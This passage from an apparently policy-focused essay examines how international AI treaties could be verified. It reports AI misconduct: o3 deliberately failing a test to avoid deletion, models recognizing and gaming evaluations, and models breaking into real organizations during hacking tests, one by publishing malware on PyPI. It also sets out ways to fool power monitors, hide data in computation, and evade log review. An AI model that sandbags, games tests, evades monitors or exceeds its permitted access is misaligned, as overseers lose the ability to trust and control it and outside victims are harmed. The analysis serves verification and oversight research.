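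A model can also sandbag without anyone training it to. O'Brien recounts in *Evaluation Awareness* that in 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers but submitted answers that earned a failing score, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

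To hide a capability only during tests, a model has to recognize when it is being tested, and newer models are better at this. The UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time, up from 72 percent for its predecessor, according to O'Brien. It mentioned being tested in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent, so an inspector reading its output would usually not know it had noticed. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the American level within months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this finding to Neo Research and names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models. Both American and Chinese inspectors would therefore face this problem.

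A model's recognition that it is being tested distorts the result only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic searched the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits for cases where treating the situation as a test shaped a real choice. It found them in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about the direction or size of the effect.

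*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a programming task on which it tended to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark reduced its cheating from 34 to 7 percent of attempts. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single task and concerns behavior rather than ability, but it shows that one sentence about testing can greatly change what a recent model does.

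A model's beliefs about the purpose of a test may affect its results more than whether it recognizes the test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled safety-related decisions in tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or the wrong purpose of the test shifted its results substantially in opposite directions. This is a problem for treaty inspections, because their purpose would be public and would probably appear in future models' training data.

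A model that recognizes a test can also score too high. While taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which test it was taking, then found and decrypted the answers, according to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026). In an inspection, such a score could lead to a false accusation. Inspectors can reduce the risk by using unpublished questions and cutting the model off from the internet.

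### Is it the right model?

A state can cheat even if none of its models sandbags. It can withhold its best model and submit a weaker one, and testers can't elicit an ability that the submitted model doesn't have. The state can also submit nothing and deny that its best model exists.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to detect whether a state is using a different model from the one inspectors tested. A computer reduces the model's weights and code to a short fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters a single number. One secure chip signs the fingerprint during the test, and another signs it when the model is in use. If the fingerprints match, inspectors know that the models match without having seen the weights. The method depends on chips that a state can't tamper with. In late 2024, the relevant feature of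 Nvidia's H100 chips worked on only one chip at a time, and Nvidia had not designed it to withstand advanced physical attacks.

Requiring an exact match may also be too strict, since developers often modify a model between outside testing and release. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping secure records of every change, which could show that the model in use differs only slightly from the tested one. But a small change can have a large effect, as training on a single example did in the sandbagging contest.

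If the model is available to customers, inspectors can repeat some tests through the ordinary service and check whether the scores match. For a model that a state uses only internally, they would have to rely partly on intelligence. They might detect a far more capable secret model by its effects on the economy or on military operations, but Scher and Thiergart warn that two of the most important uses, AI research and cyber operations, may be hard to detect. Inspectors can also look for the chips that an undeclared model would need to run.

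A state could also submit the right model after training it to hide an ability. The red team in the sandbagging contest was in a similar position. Harack and colleagues doubt that even experts with full access would reliably detect the concealment. They suggest using the state's training method to build small models on known data, which would show how capable a larger model should be. A submitted model that fell well short of that would look suspicious.

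Even an honest test of a single model can miss what several models can do together. Harack and colleagues point out that a state might build a powerful system out of smaller models that each pass the test. Inspectors would need to know how the models exchange data and which of them control others, and the inspected state might consider this information secret too.

### Secrets on both sides

The inspected state wants to protect its weights, because a rival that copied them would have the model. The inspecting state wants to keep its test questions secret, because a state that knew them could train its model to fail those questions while keeping the underlying ability. The questions may also be dangerous, since a thorough test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon reveals something about how to build one.

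Inspectors could also use secret questions to spy on the inspected state. Harack and colleagues give the example of testing whether a military model recognizes a particular camouflage pattern. The answer could expose a weakness in the inspected state's forces, although it has nothing to do with the treaty. The inspected state would want a program to screen the questions, the inspecting state would want to check that program, and it is not obvious where these checks would end.

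Harack and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem. They suggest giving experts from neutral countries more access than either rival would allow the other, and using publicly known programs to screen secret tests. A state could evade that screening, but only with some effort. The inspected state could always refuse a test, though refusing one that seemed reasonable would look suspicious.

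### A jointly verified data center

As their main remedy, Harack and colleagues propose a data center in a neutral country, which both states would check when it is built and monitor afterwards. Nothing would enter or leave without both states' consent. The inspected state would load its model, and the inspecting state would load its questions. Both would approve the program that runs the test, and a technique called confidential computing would hide each side's data from the other. The test would release only the verdict. Each state might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory if someone attacked the building.

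If the automatic tests left a dispute unresolved, human assessors could examine some of the material inside the facility. They would report only a yes or no on each question, perhaps by raising a flag visible to both sides from outside. Microsoft and Huawei set a partial precedent by letting governments study their source code in tightly controlled rooms. But assessors would remember what they saw, so Harack and colleagues consider barring them from working for any government or major AI company for some years. They also consider having assessors live on an isolated site, but think this would be unworkable in most cases.

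A yes-or-no answer reveals very little about a model with billions of weights, but the answer to a well-chosen question can still reveal a secret, as in the camouflage example. Questions therefore still need screening, even with the data center.

Elicitation is also hard to fit into a program that both sides approve in advance, because an inspector would want to keep changing methods in response to what it found, as the blue team did in the sandbagging contest. Each new attempt at fine-tuning might need the inspected state's approval, which would give that state many chances to delay or refuse. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the two states might eventually build an AI system that both trust to do the testing, though they would then have to verify that system as well.

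The biggest obstacle may be security. Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, but they know of no robust public solution to some of the security problems. When they wrote, experts did not believe that any civilian AI data center could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber forces. Disconnecting the facility from all networks would help, but the two governments would then find it harder to monitor remotely. Harack and colleagues say much of AI verification depends on whether such a facility is feasible.

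The nearest existing practice is far less demanding. The UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot program of safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). The institute is a government body and the other participants had agreed to work with it, so the pilot did not involve a hostile state.

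Scher and Thiergart observe that outside testing relies almost entirely on trust that developers are not acting as adversaries. Charnock and colleagues note, for example, that OpenAI once told the testing group METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. A rival government would have little reason to accept such a statement and would want to see the internal results itself.

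## Can monitoring of computing power stand in for testing?

A model can fail a test and still have the ability being tested, so several draft treaties limit the computation used in training, which is easier to measure. They ban training any model with more than a set number of operations (single additions or multiplications), rather than banning any model that can break into a hardened network. Models trained with more operations tend to be more capable, so the limit should keep the most dangerous abilities out of reach. Inspectors have to find out what the chips have been used for, but they don't have to test the model or guess whether it is deliberately underperforming. Scher and Thiergart think the size of a training run is only sometimes a proxy for risk. They use it partly because inspectors could verify it by locating the chips, setting aside those that couldn't support a large run,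 and checking the rest.

Inspectors can count chips because few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten in *How to Catch a GPU*, only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits, only three firms make the fast memory, and TSMC dominates the final packaging. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data center, and in the worst case governments could halt production. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, since developers can spread training over many sites and a hidden site may be hard to find. Someone would still have to find the chips sold before the treaty.

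### How many operations is too many?

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they manage 40 percent of that rate. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the cluster's total over 90 days is

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

The table shows how long the same cluster would take to reach some existing and proposed thresholds.

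| Operations | What the figure marks | Time for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Ban in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ | Extra duties under the EU's AI Act; ban in another treaty proposal | 29 days |
| 10²⁶ | California's 2025 law on frontier AI; a former US reporting rule | 290 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Estimated training of xAI's Grok 4 | 4 years |
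| 10²⁷ | Ban in two further treaty proposals | 8 years |

None of the laws in the table bans a model for its size. Above the European threshold, developers have duties such as evaluating the model and reducing serious risks. The US rule, which lapsed in 2025, required only a report. The thresholds in the proposed bans, which Koopmanschap and Barten compare, differ by a factor of a thousand. The strictest proposal, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would also monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. A cluster of that size would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

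The estimate for Grok 4 comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and hardware. Grok 4's training run is the largest the group lists, and it finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest runs would have passed 10²⁷ by 2026, so even the loosest proposals would ban them. Leading developers also have far more than 10,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If all of them could work on one job, they would finish the 90-day run in about half a day.

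Outsiders can't always tell how many operations went into training a model. When developers publish too little, Epoch AI estimates a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores. This is reasonable for research, but it would be circular for a treaty that counts operations because the parties don't trust test scores, so inspectors would have to get the count from the chips.

### Finding chips that nobody declared

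According to Koopmanschap and Barten, governments have to stop monitored chips from doing banned work, stop new chips from escaping monitoring, and find existing chips that are not monitored. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the threshold falls, because the other two tasks deal with chips that somebody already knows about.

A data center with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. It needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square meters. A program that classifies satellite images found every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. At 1 megawatt, or about 1,000 chips, a site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning. Electricity records don't help much at that size either, because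 millions of businesses draw a similar load.

The cluster in the example is therefore about as small as satellites can reliably find. In a month, a cluster a tenth of its size could reach the Institute's limit of 10²⁴ operations, and the chips in the container could do it in less than ten months. A state that wants such a low threshold has to find sites that look like ordinary buildings.

Public information covers only part of the world's stock of frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located the sites of 15 percent of the 20.2 million in existence, though it was looking only for large sites, and had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. This gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. If a state is actively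 hiding a site, they can't rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although a site with 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. Their 10-megawatt limit rests on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Large sites are easier to study, even in a rival country. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, in Tennessee. But inspectors would have to look beyond famous laboratories, because Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Some sites might also be underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal a cluster on the seabed, and notes that nobody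 had seriously investigated this before. It is unclear whether anyone could build an underwater cluster large enough to train a leading model.

### Accounting for the declared chips

At a declared site, inspectors know where the chips are but have to establish what they are being used for. The limited supply of chips helps here too, because inspectors can check the operator's register of every job to see whether enough chip-hours are left over for a banned training run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting.

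The 10,000-chip cluster can supply 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. A run of 10²⁵ operations would use about a third of them, so inspectors would have to account for the other two-thirds to rule it out. For a run of 10²⁴ operations, which would use only 3 percent, they would have to account for 97 percent. Lower thresholds require both more precise accounting at declared sites and a better search for hidden ones.

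*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by researchers at the American policy institute RAND, proposes six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Each layer, if fully implemented, is supposed to be enough by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of what they run | The supplier may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
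| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Inspectors need a way to show that the chips did only the declared work |
| Analog sensors | Meters help estimate total computation, and inspectors repeat samples of the declared work | Operators may design code to fool the repetition |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations through protected channels | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
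| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The last three layers could provide some assurance with little preparation. The RAND team expects that a state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. As of 2025, the unfinished work included designing suitable taps and sensors, building small computing clusters that both sides could secure, making tamper-proof enclosures for servers, and getting well-vetted security designs into leading chips.

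Security features in chips might eventually leave the smallest margin of error. They could also help locate chips, since the time a chip takes to answer signals from servers around the world shows roughly where it is. But each chip identifies itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

Scher and Thiergart favor a cruder safeguard that wouldn't require access to anyone's code. Inspectors could let chips exchange data quickly within groups of, say, 128, but only slowly with chips outside the group. The slow connection could carry a chatbot's text but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could limit connections this way with minor changes to existing equipment.

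### What electricity reveals

A meter on a chip's power supply appeals to a distrustful inspector because its readings don't pass through the operator's software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute*, calculated how much hidden work even a perfect meter could miss. It could miss some because operations don't all use the same amount of energy. On an Nvidia A100 chip, 16-bit arithmetic used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied. Hidden work in a simpler 8-bit format could use as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation.

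An operator could therefore do its declared work at the low energy per operation, while the inspector had to allow for the high one. The difference would supply enough energy for (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51, or about two, hidden operations for every declared one. The hidden work also needs time on the chip, so the danger is greatest when the chip is only partly busy. In the worst case, a chip declared to be 42 percent busy could hide 1.16 times as much work as it could do in the whole period in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work in the 8-bit format runs twice as fast.

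This is an upper bound; the team showed only that an operator could hide at least 0.41 of the chip's capacity. If inspectors can repeat the declared work under the conditions they observed, and can impose further restrictions, the bound falls to 0.059. At that fraction of its rated capacity, the 10,000-chip cluster could still perform about 5 × 10²⁴ hidden operations in 90 days, which is below the European threshold but several times the Institute's limit.

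Other researchers have asked the simpler question of whether a chip is training a model or running one. Each training step ends with an update to the weights, during which the chip mostly waits for its memory and draws less current. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks that did not involve AI. A classifier distinguished between training, running a model and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

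They then tried four ways of disguising training, testing each one with a classifier trained on the other three. The classifier detected three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time. The hardest disguise mixed small updates to part of the model into long stretches of ordinary use, and the classifier detected it only 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule that checked for the brief drop in power raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so even a cheater who escaped detection would train more slowly. An earlier experiment, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), used the chips' own sensors and also did well against most disguises. But the operator's software reports those readings, so the operator could falsify them.

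Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reversed the method by having the inspector record the chip's supply current while it does only its declared work, then raise an alarm whenever the current later looks different. The inspector therefore does not need to guess how a cheater might disguise training. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the monitor caught all 188 complete episodes in which training alternated with declared work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

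However, the operator can cheat while the inspector is making the reference recordings. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training, 90 seconds in total, to the 340 stretches used to set the alarm threshold reduced detection of one disguise to zero, without causing extra alarms on legitimate work. Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the recordings and regularly run hidden training of their own to test whether the monitor detects it. An alarm shows only that the work was undeclared, which may have an innocent explanation.

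All these measurements came from single chips, and Kimpson's model was tiny by current standards. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) extends the idea to a whole data center, but only with simulated power readings.

### Repeating the work

Inspectors can also check a sample of the declared computations by running them again. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes how they could get reliable records for this. A gateway on every cable connecting the cluster to the outside world would reduce the traffic to hashes, which are short fingerprints like those that can identify a model's weights. The inspector would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Later, the inspector could pick some hashes and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility similar to the jointly verified data center proposed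 for tests. The facility would then repeat the computation.

An operator might try to hide the results of secret work in the traffic. To prevent this, the gateway would overwrite spare fields with random numbers that both sides had helped to generate, and would send data on a fixed schedule. Optical splitters would give each side a copy of the signals, so neither would have to trust the other's processors. Nobody has built the full device, but the team expects a demonstration model to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small group of engineers.

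The biggest remaining leak is in the model's answers. Repeating a computation often gives a slightly different result, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide a message in them. The team estimates the leak at about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

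*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that much of this apparent randomness is avoidable. Chips round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type of chip, the software, how the operator divides the model among chips, and how many requests it processes together. When Cankaya kept these constant, repeated runs matched exactly, except with some software that adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. He also wrote a program that reproduced the results of four types of Nvidia chip on ordinary processors. In one test, it matched all 71 million intermediate values from part of a small language model.

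The inspector would then have no reason to accept small differences, so an operator could no longer hide messages in them. Processing a secret request alongside the declared ones would also often change the rounding in the answers to the declared requests.

Repeating everything would be far too expensive, but a sample is enough. If a fraction p of the records is false and the inspector repeats k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

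1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An inspector who samples 3,200 records has a 96 percent chance of catching an operator who falsifies one in a thousand, no matter how many records there are. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens to hundreds of processors. But a sample can't include a job that left no record, so inspectors would still need taps and meters to show that the records are complete.

Cankaya's results cover running a model but not training one, which is a serious gap for a treaty that limits training. Training software more often adds numbers in the order they arrive, although developers can choose versions that use a fixed order.

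Some teams have begun to build these systems. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo describes its pilot, which combines network taps and repeated computation on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing is running a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded red team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. These projects should show whether the methods work on more than one chip, but neither tests them in a building owned by a hostile government.

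### When operations stop tracking ability

Even with perfect accounting, a threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations. If the number needed halved every year, then after five years about 310 of today's chips could do the work of the 10,000-chip cluster in the same 90 days, and satellites would probably miss them. Governments would have to repeatedly lower the threshold to keep the same ability banned, and each reduction would make hidden clusters harder to find.

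Distributed training causes a similar problem even if algorithms don't improve. Twenty sites with 500 chips each could do the same work as the original cluster if they lost little time exchanging data. Each would draw about half a megawatt. Slowing the connections between groups of chips would help at declared sites, but inspectors can't do this at sites they don't know about.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the answers of a larger one. The small model may gain much of the larger model's ability with relatively few operations of its own. A treaty could add the larger model's operations to the small model's total, but inspectors would have to know which model supplied the answers, and it might be a foreign one that the developer reached over the internet.

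The later stages of training can also matter more than their share of the computing power suggests. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing power than the earlier GPT-4.5, partly because expanding later training brought better returns. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse this decline, so total operations may remain a useful guide over longer periods. The Institute's draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for later training, which the container of 100 chips could reach in a month.

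A finished model can often do better, without further training, if it reasons for longer, makes several attempts or works with copies of itself. None of this counts towards a limit on training. Epoch AI estimates that serving users took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. The boundary between training and use is also blurred, since a model learning from rewards spends much of its training producing answers, just as it does for customers. Legitimate training of this kind might resemble the mixed disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect.

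A compute threshold is therefore more useful for choosing which models inspectors should test than for replacing the tests. A very large training run is a good reason to examine a model closely, but a small one doesn't show that the model is harmless.

### Restricting the research itself

Some advocates of a halt in AI development would ban research as well as large training runs, to slow the improvement of algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help governments verify such a ban, but leaves open which research it should cover. A research ban supports a capability prohibition, but it forbids something people do, so much of the evidence would come from people.

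Small experiments would be almost impossible to find. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no way to reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to learn which are worth using.

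Reviewing the code for training runs on monitored clusters gives inspectors a second chance to catch a violation, because they can look for methods that were unknown when the ban began. A secret team that invented a better algorithm would risk discovery if it used the algorithm on the largest known clusters, though it could still use it on hidden ones.

For organizations that admit to doing related work, Scher suggests resident auditors, like those the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept at nuclear power plants since 1978. AI programs could also screen the organizations' code and report only suspected violations. For covert projects, he relies mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Whistleblowers could receive asylum for their families, as well as payments like those from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since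 2010. International inspectors might also search suspected sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states the right to demand such inspections, but no state has used it.

Many of these powers could do harm. Scher acknowledges that a government could use searches and monitoring of researchers' computers to suppress legitimate science or political opponents.

Scher also reintroduces capability tests, which compute limits were meant to avoid. If a treaty has frozen both chips and research, a declared model that becomes much more capable suggests that somebody is cheating. Scher would treat this as a reason to investigate rather than as proof, partly because models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

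Few people, perhaps tens of thousands, can advance the most capable models, which makes interviews and whistleblowing more practical. This advantage may not last once AI systems can do the research themselves, because a covert project would then need chips and a capable model but few human experts who might report it. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem for a research ban, especially if AI systems can do the research before governments reach an agreement.

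## Can a banned behavior be detected in deployed systems?

A behavior ban could forbid an AI system from copying itself without permission, resisting shutdown, or breaking into networks without authorization. Limits on chips and research would aim to keep anyone from building a dangerous system, but a behavior ban lets developers build one, so inspectors have to look for traces of the forbidden acts.

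### Events and tendencies

A ban on a behavior can forbid either an event or a tendency. A rule that no AI system may copy itself to an outside server without permission forbids an event, so one reliable record of it happening can prove a violation. Inspectors would need more evidence to enforce a rule that no developer may run a system inclined to copy itself, because they would have to put the system in many situations where it could do so and count how often it did.

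Self-copying is the easiest of the three behaviors to treat as an event. A large model's weights can take up a terabyte, so a copy leaving a data center should appear in the records of outgoing traffic, and the copy would need chips to run on. Developers also move models between sites for ordinary reasons, so inspectors would need to see who approved the transfer. An agent could also send only its instructions and notes to a rented server, which would then call the original model through a customer account. This would be harder to spot because very little data would move, and a treaty would have to specify whether it counts as self-copying.

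Resistance to shutdown can occur only when somebody tries to shut the system down. The evidence is the stop command and whatever the system did next, such as disabling the command or moving its work to another machine. The operator is usually the only witness. A year of logs without a violation may mean only that nobody tried to stop the system mid-task. Inspectors would learn more by staging shutdowns, but they would then be testing the system's tendency to resist rather than detecting resistance in ordinary use, and recent models often recognize tests.

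An intrusion has an outside victim, so it leaves records on both the attacker's and the victim's systems. It is harder to decide whether the intrusion was "unauthorized". In several cases in 2026, people told models to break into a fictional company, and the models broke into real ones.

A single incident can also give a false picture of how a model tends to behave. In one of those cases, an internal research model at Anthropic broke into a company's systems and stopped when it identified them as real. For its September 2026 assessment of the incidents, Anthropic re-ran the model from earlier points in the record, and it kept attacking in most reruns. Anthropic also built a simulation resembling its worst incident. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful in roughly 80 percent of runs, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.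 The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world, and a rival government would have even less reason to rely on them.

### Who holds the evidence?

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can show | Could a rival get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of instructions, reasoning, actions and traffic | The developer, and sometimes a testing firm or customer | What the system did and what people had told it to do | Only by agreement or by spying |
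| Alerts from automated monitors | The developer | Acts that the monitor's designers expected | Only by agreement or by spying |
| User reports | Customers and the developer | Odd behavior in ordinary use | Some, from public complaints or its own citizens |
| Victims' records | The organization that the system attacked | That someone broke in, and how | Yes, if the victim is in its country or publishes them |
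| Incident databases | Anyone | What the press or volunteers have reported | Yes |

The developer's logs are the best evidence of compliance with all three bans, and they may be the only evidence for the shutdown ban. Logs of hacking tests also contain attack methods, which gives a state another reason to withhold them.

Nobody can read all the logs, so developers use monitors, programs (often AI models themselves) that scan the logs for trouble. Some work in real time and can block an action, while others work afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation records, automatically and after the fact. After the intrusions, Anthropic built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. The company says that improving its monitoring gets harder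 as models advance. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) also found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

Developers also choose what information to pass on. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which is about people misusing its models, mentions sharing intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate".

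Anyone can read incident databases, but they add little to news coverage. When a Meta model broke into another company's systems during a test, the OECD's database ended up with two entries on it, both with AI-generated summaries. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says no damage occurred, while *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) describes unauthorized changes to the victim's systems. A government counting entries would count one intrusion twice, and it couldn't tell from the summaries whether the model had altered anything. The AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* page, named after the Meta model, also lists the case, but says only that it "reportedly" happened.

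### How many records must an inspector read?

Suppose a rival does get access to the logs. The formula for catching false records of computation also works here. If a fraction f of the records shows a violation, the chance that n random draws catch at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If one record in 1,000 shows a violation, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 randomly chosen records (ln 0.05 / ln 0.999) to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one.

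Real violations may be far rarer than that. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, of which six, or about one in 23,500, involved break-ins at real organizations. An inspector who read 3,000 of those runs would have had a 12 percent chance of finding any of the six. For a 95 percent chance, the inspector would have to read about 70,000 runs by the formula, or about 55,000 if no run is drawn twice.

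A random sample with no violations also doesn't rule them out. If 3,000 random records contain none, the inspector can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.1 percent. But a rate just under 0.1 percent would still mean nearly 481,000 violations in a set as large as the one Anthropic later searched, which had about 481 million records. Random sampling can therefore help verify a ban on a tendency, by showing that a system doesn't misbehave often, but it is a poor way to enforce a ban on an event that must never happen.

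The calculation also rests on three assumptions that a rival would dispute.

**The logs must be complete.** Anthropic's first review left out a set of records that also involved internet access. The company found them in August while assembling material for METR, the outside testing group. They contained a fourth intrusion, from January. Sampling the original 141,006 runs could not have revealed it, however large the sample. Anthropic had good reason to want a full list and still missed some records, and a state that was cheating would leave records out on purpose. Taps and meters might eventually prove that the logs are complete.

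**The selection must be random.** An operator who knows in advance which records the inspector will draw can remove evidence of violations from them. Violations may also cluster, as they did here: four of the six runs came from the same test and hit the same company. Inspectors could do better by starting with the riskiest records. Anthropic first scanned its 481 million records for signs of internet access, then looked more closely at the 9.2 million that remained. But searching the risky records doesn't show how common violations are in the rest, and the inspected state would have to let a rival decide which of its records looked risky.

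**The inspector recognizes a violation on reading it.** If a reviewer spots only a fraction r of the violations in the sample, f in the formula becomes rf. A reviewer who misses half of them needs about 6,000 records instead of 3,000. If the reviewer always misses one kind of violation, no sample is large enough to detect it. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, and they would have missed its worst incident because the reasoning led them to classify the target as simulated. Each run also involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even one record takes a lot of reading. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million records, but a Chinese inspector is unlikely to accept Claude's review of its own behavior.

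### The intrusions of 2026

The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google all occurred in tests by Irregular, a firm that evaluates AI models' hacking ability. The models were playing "capture the flag", an exercise in which the player breaks into a machine to retrieve hidden information. The test environments were supposed to have no internet connection, but a configuration error left them connected. OpenAI's agent instead got online by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

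| Developer | When it happened | Who found out, and when | Who disclosed it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 9 to 13 | Hugging Face, the victim, that week; OpenAI recognized it as its own on July 20 | Hugging Face on July 16, OpenAI on July 21 |
| Anthropic | One in January, three from April onward | Anthropic, three on July 24 and one in August | Anthropic, on July 30 and in September |
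| Meta | May | Irregular told Meta in late July | Meta, on August 5, after a press report |
| Google | May | Irregular told Google in late July | Google, on September 18, after a press report |

Meta's date comes from *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), which places all the incidents in May. That can't be right for Anthropic's, so Meta's date is uncertain too.

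Most of this seems to have become known because one victim, Hugging Face, noticed its intruder. OpenAI then disclosed its part, and two days later Anthropic began reviewing its own tests. It found three intrusions within a day and told Irregular on July 27. Until that review, neither company had known about the open connection. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, whose company helps others manage software vulnerabilities, as saying she was "taken aback by how long it took them to detect" the behavior.

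In the worst of Anthropic's cases, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get a fictional company to install malicious software. It failed to find money for a phone number to register an email address, so it found a free email provider and published the software on PyPI, the public site from which most Python programs are installed. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get into the company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, even after recognizing that the company was real.

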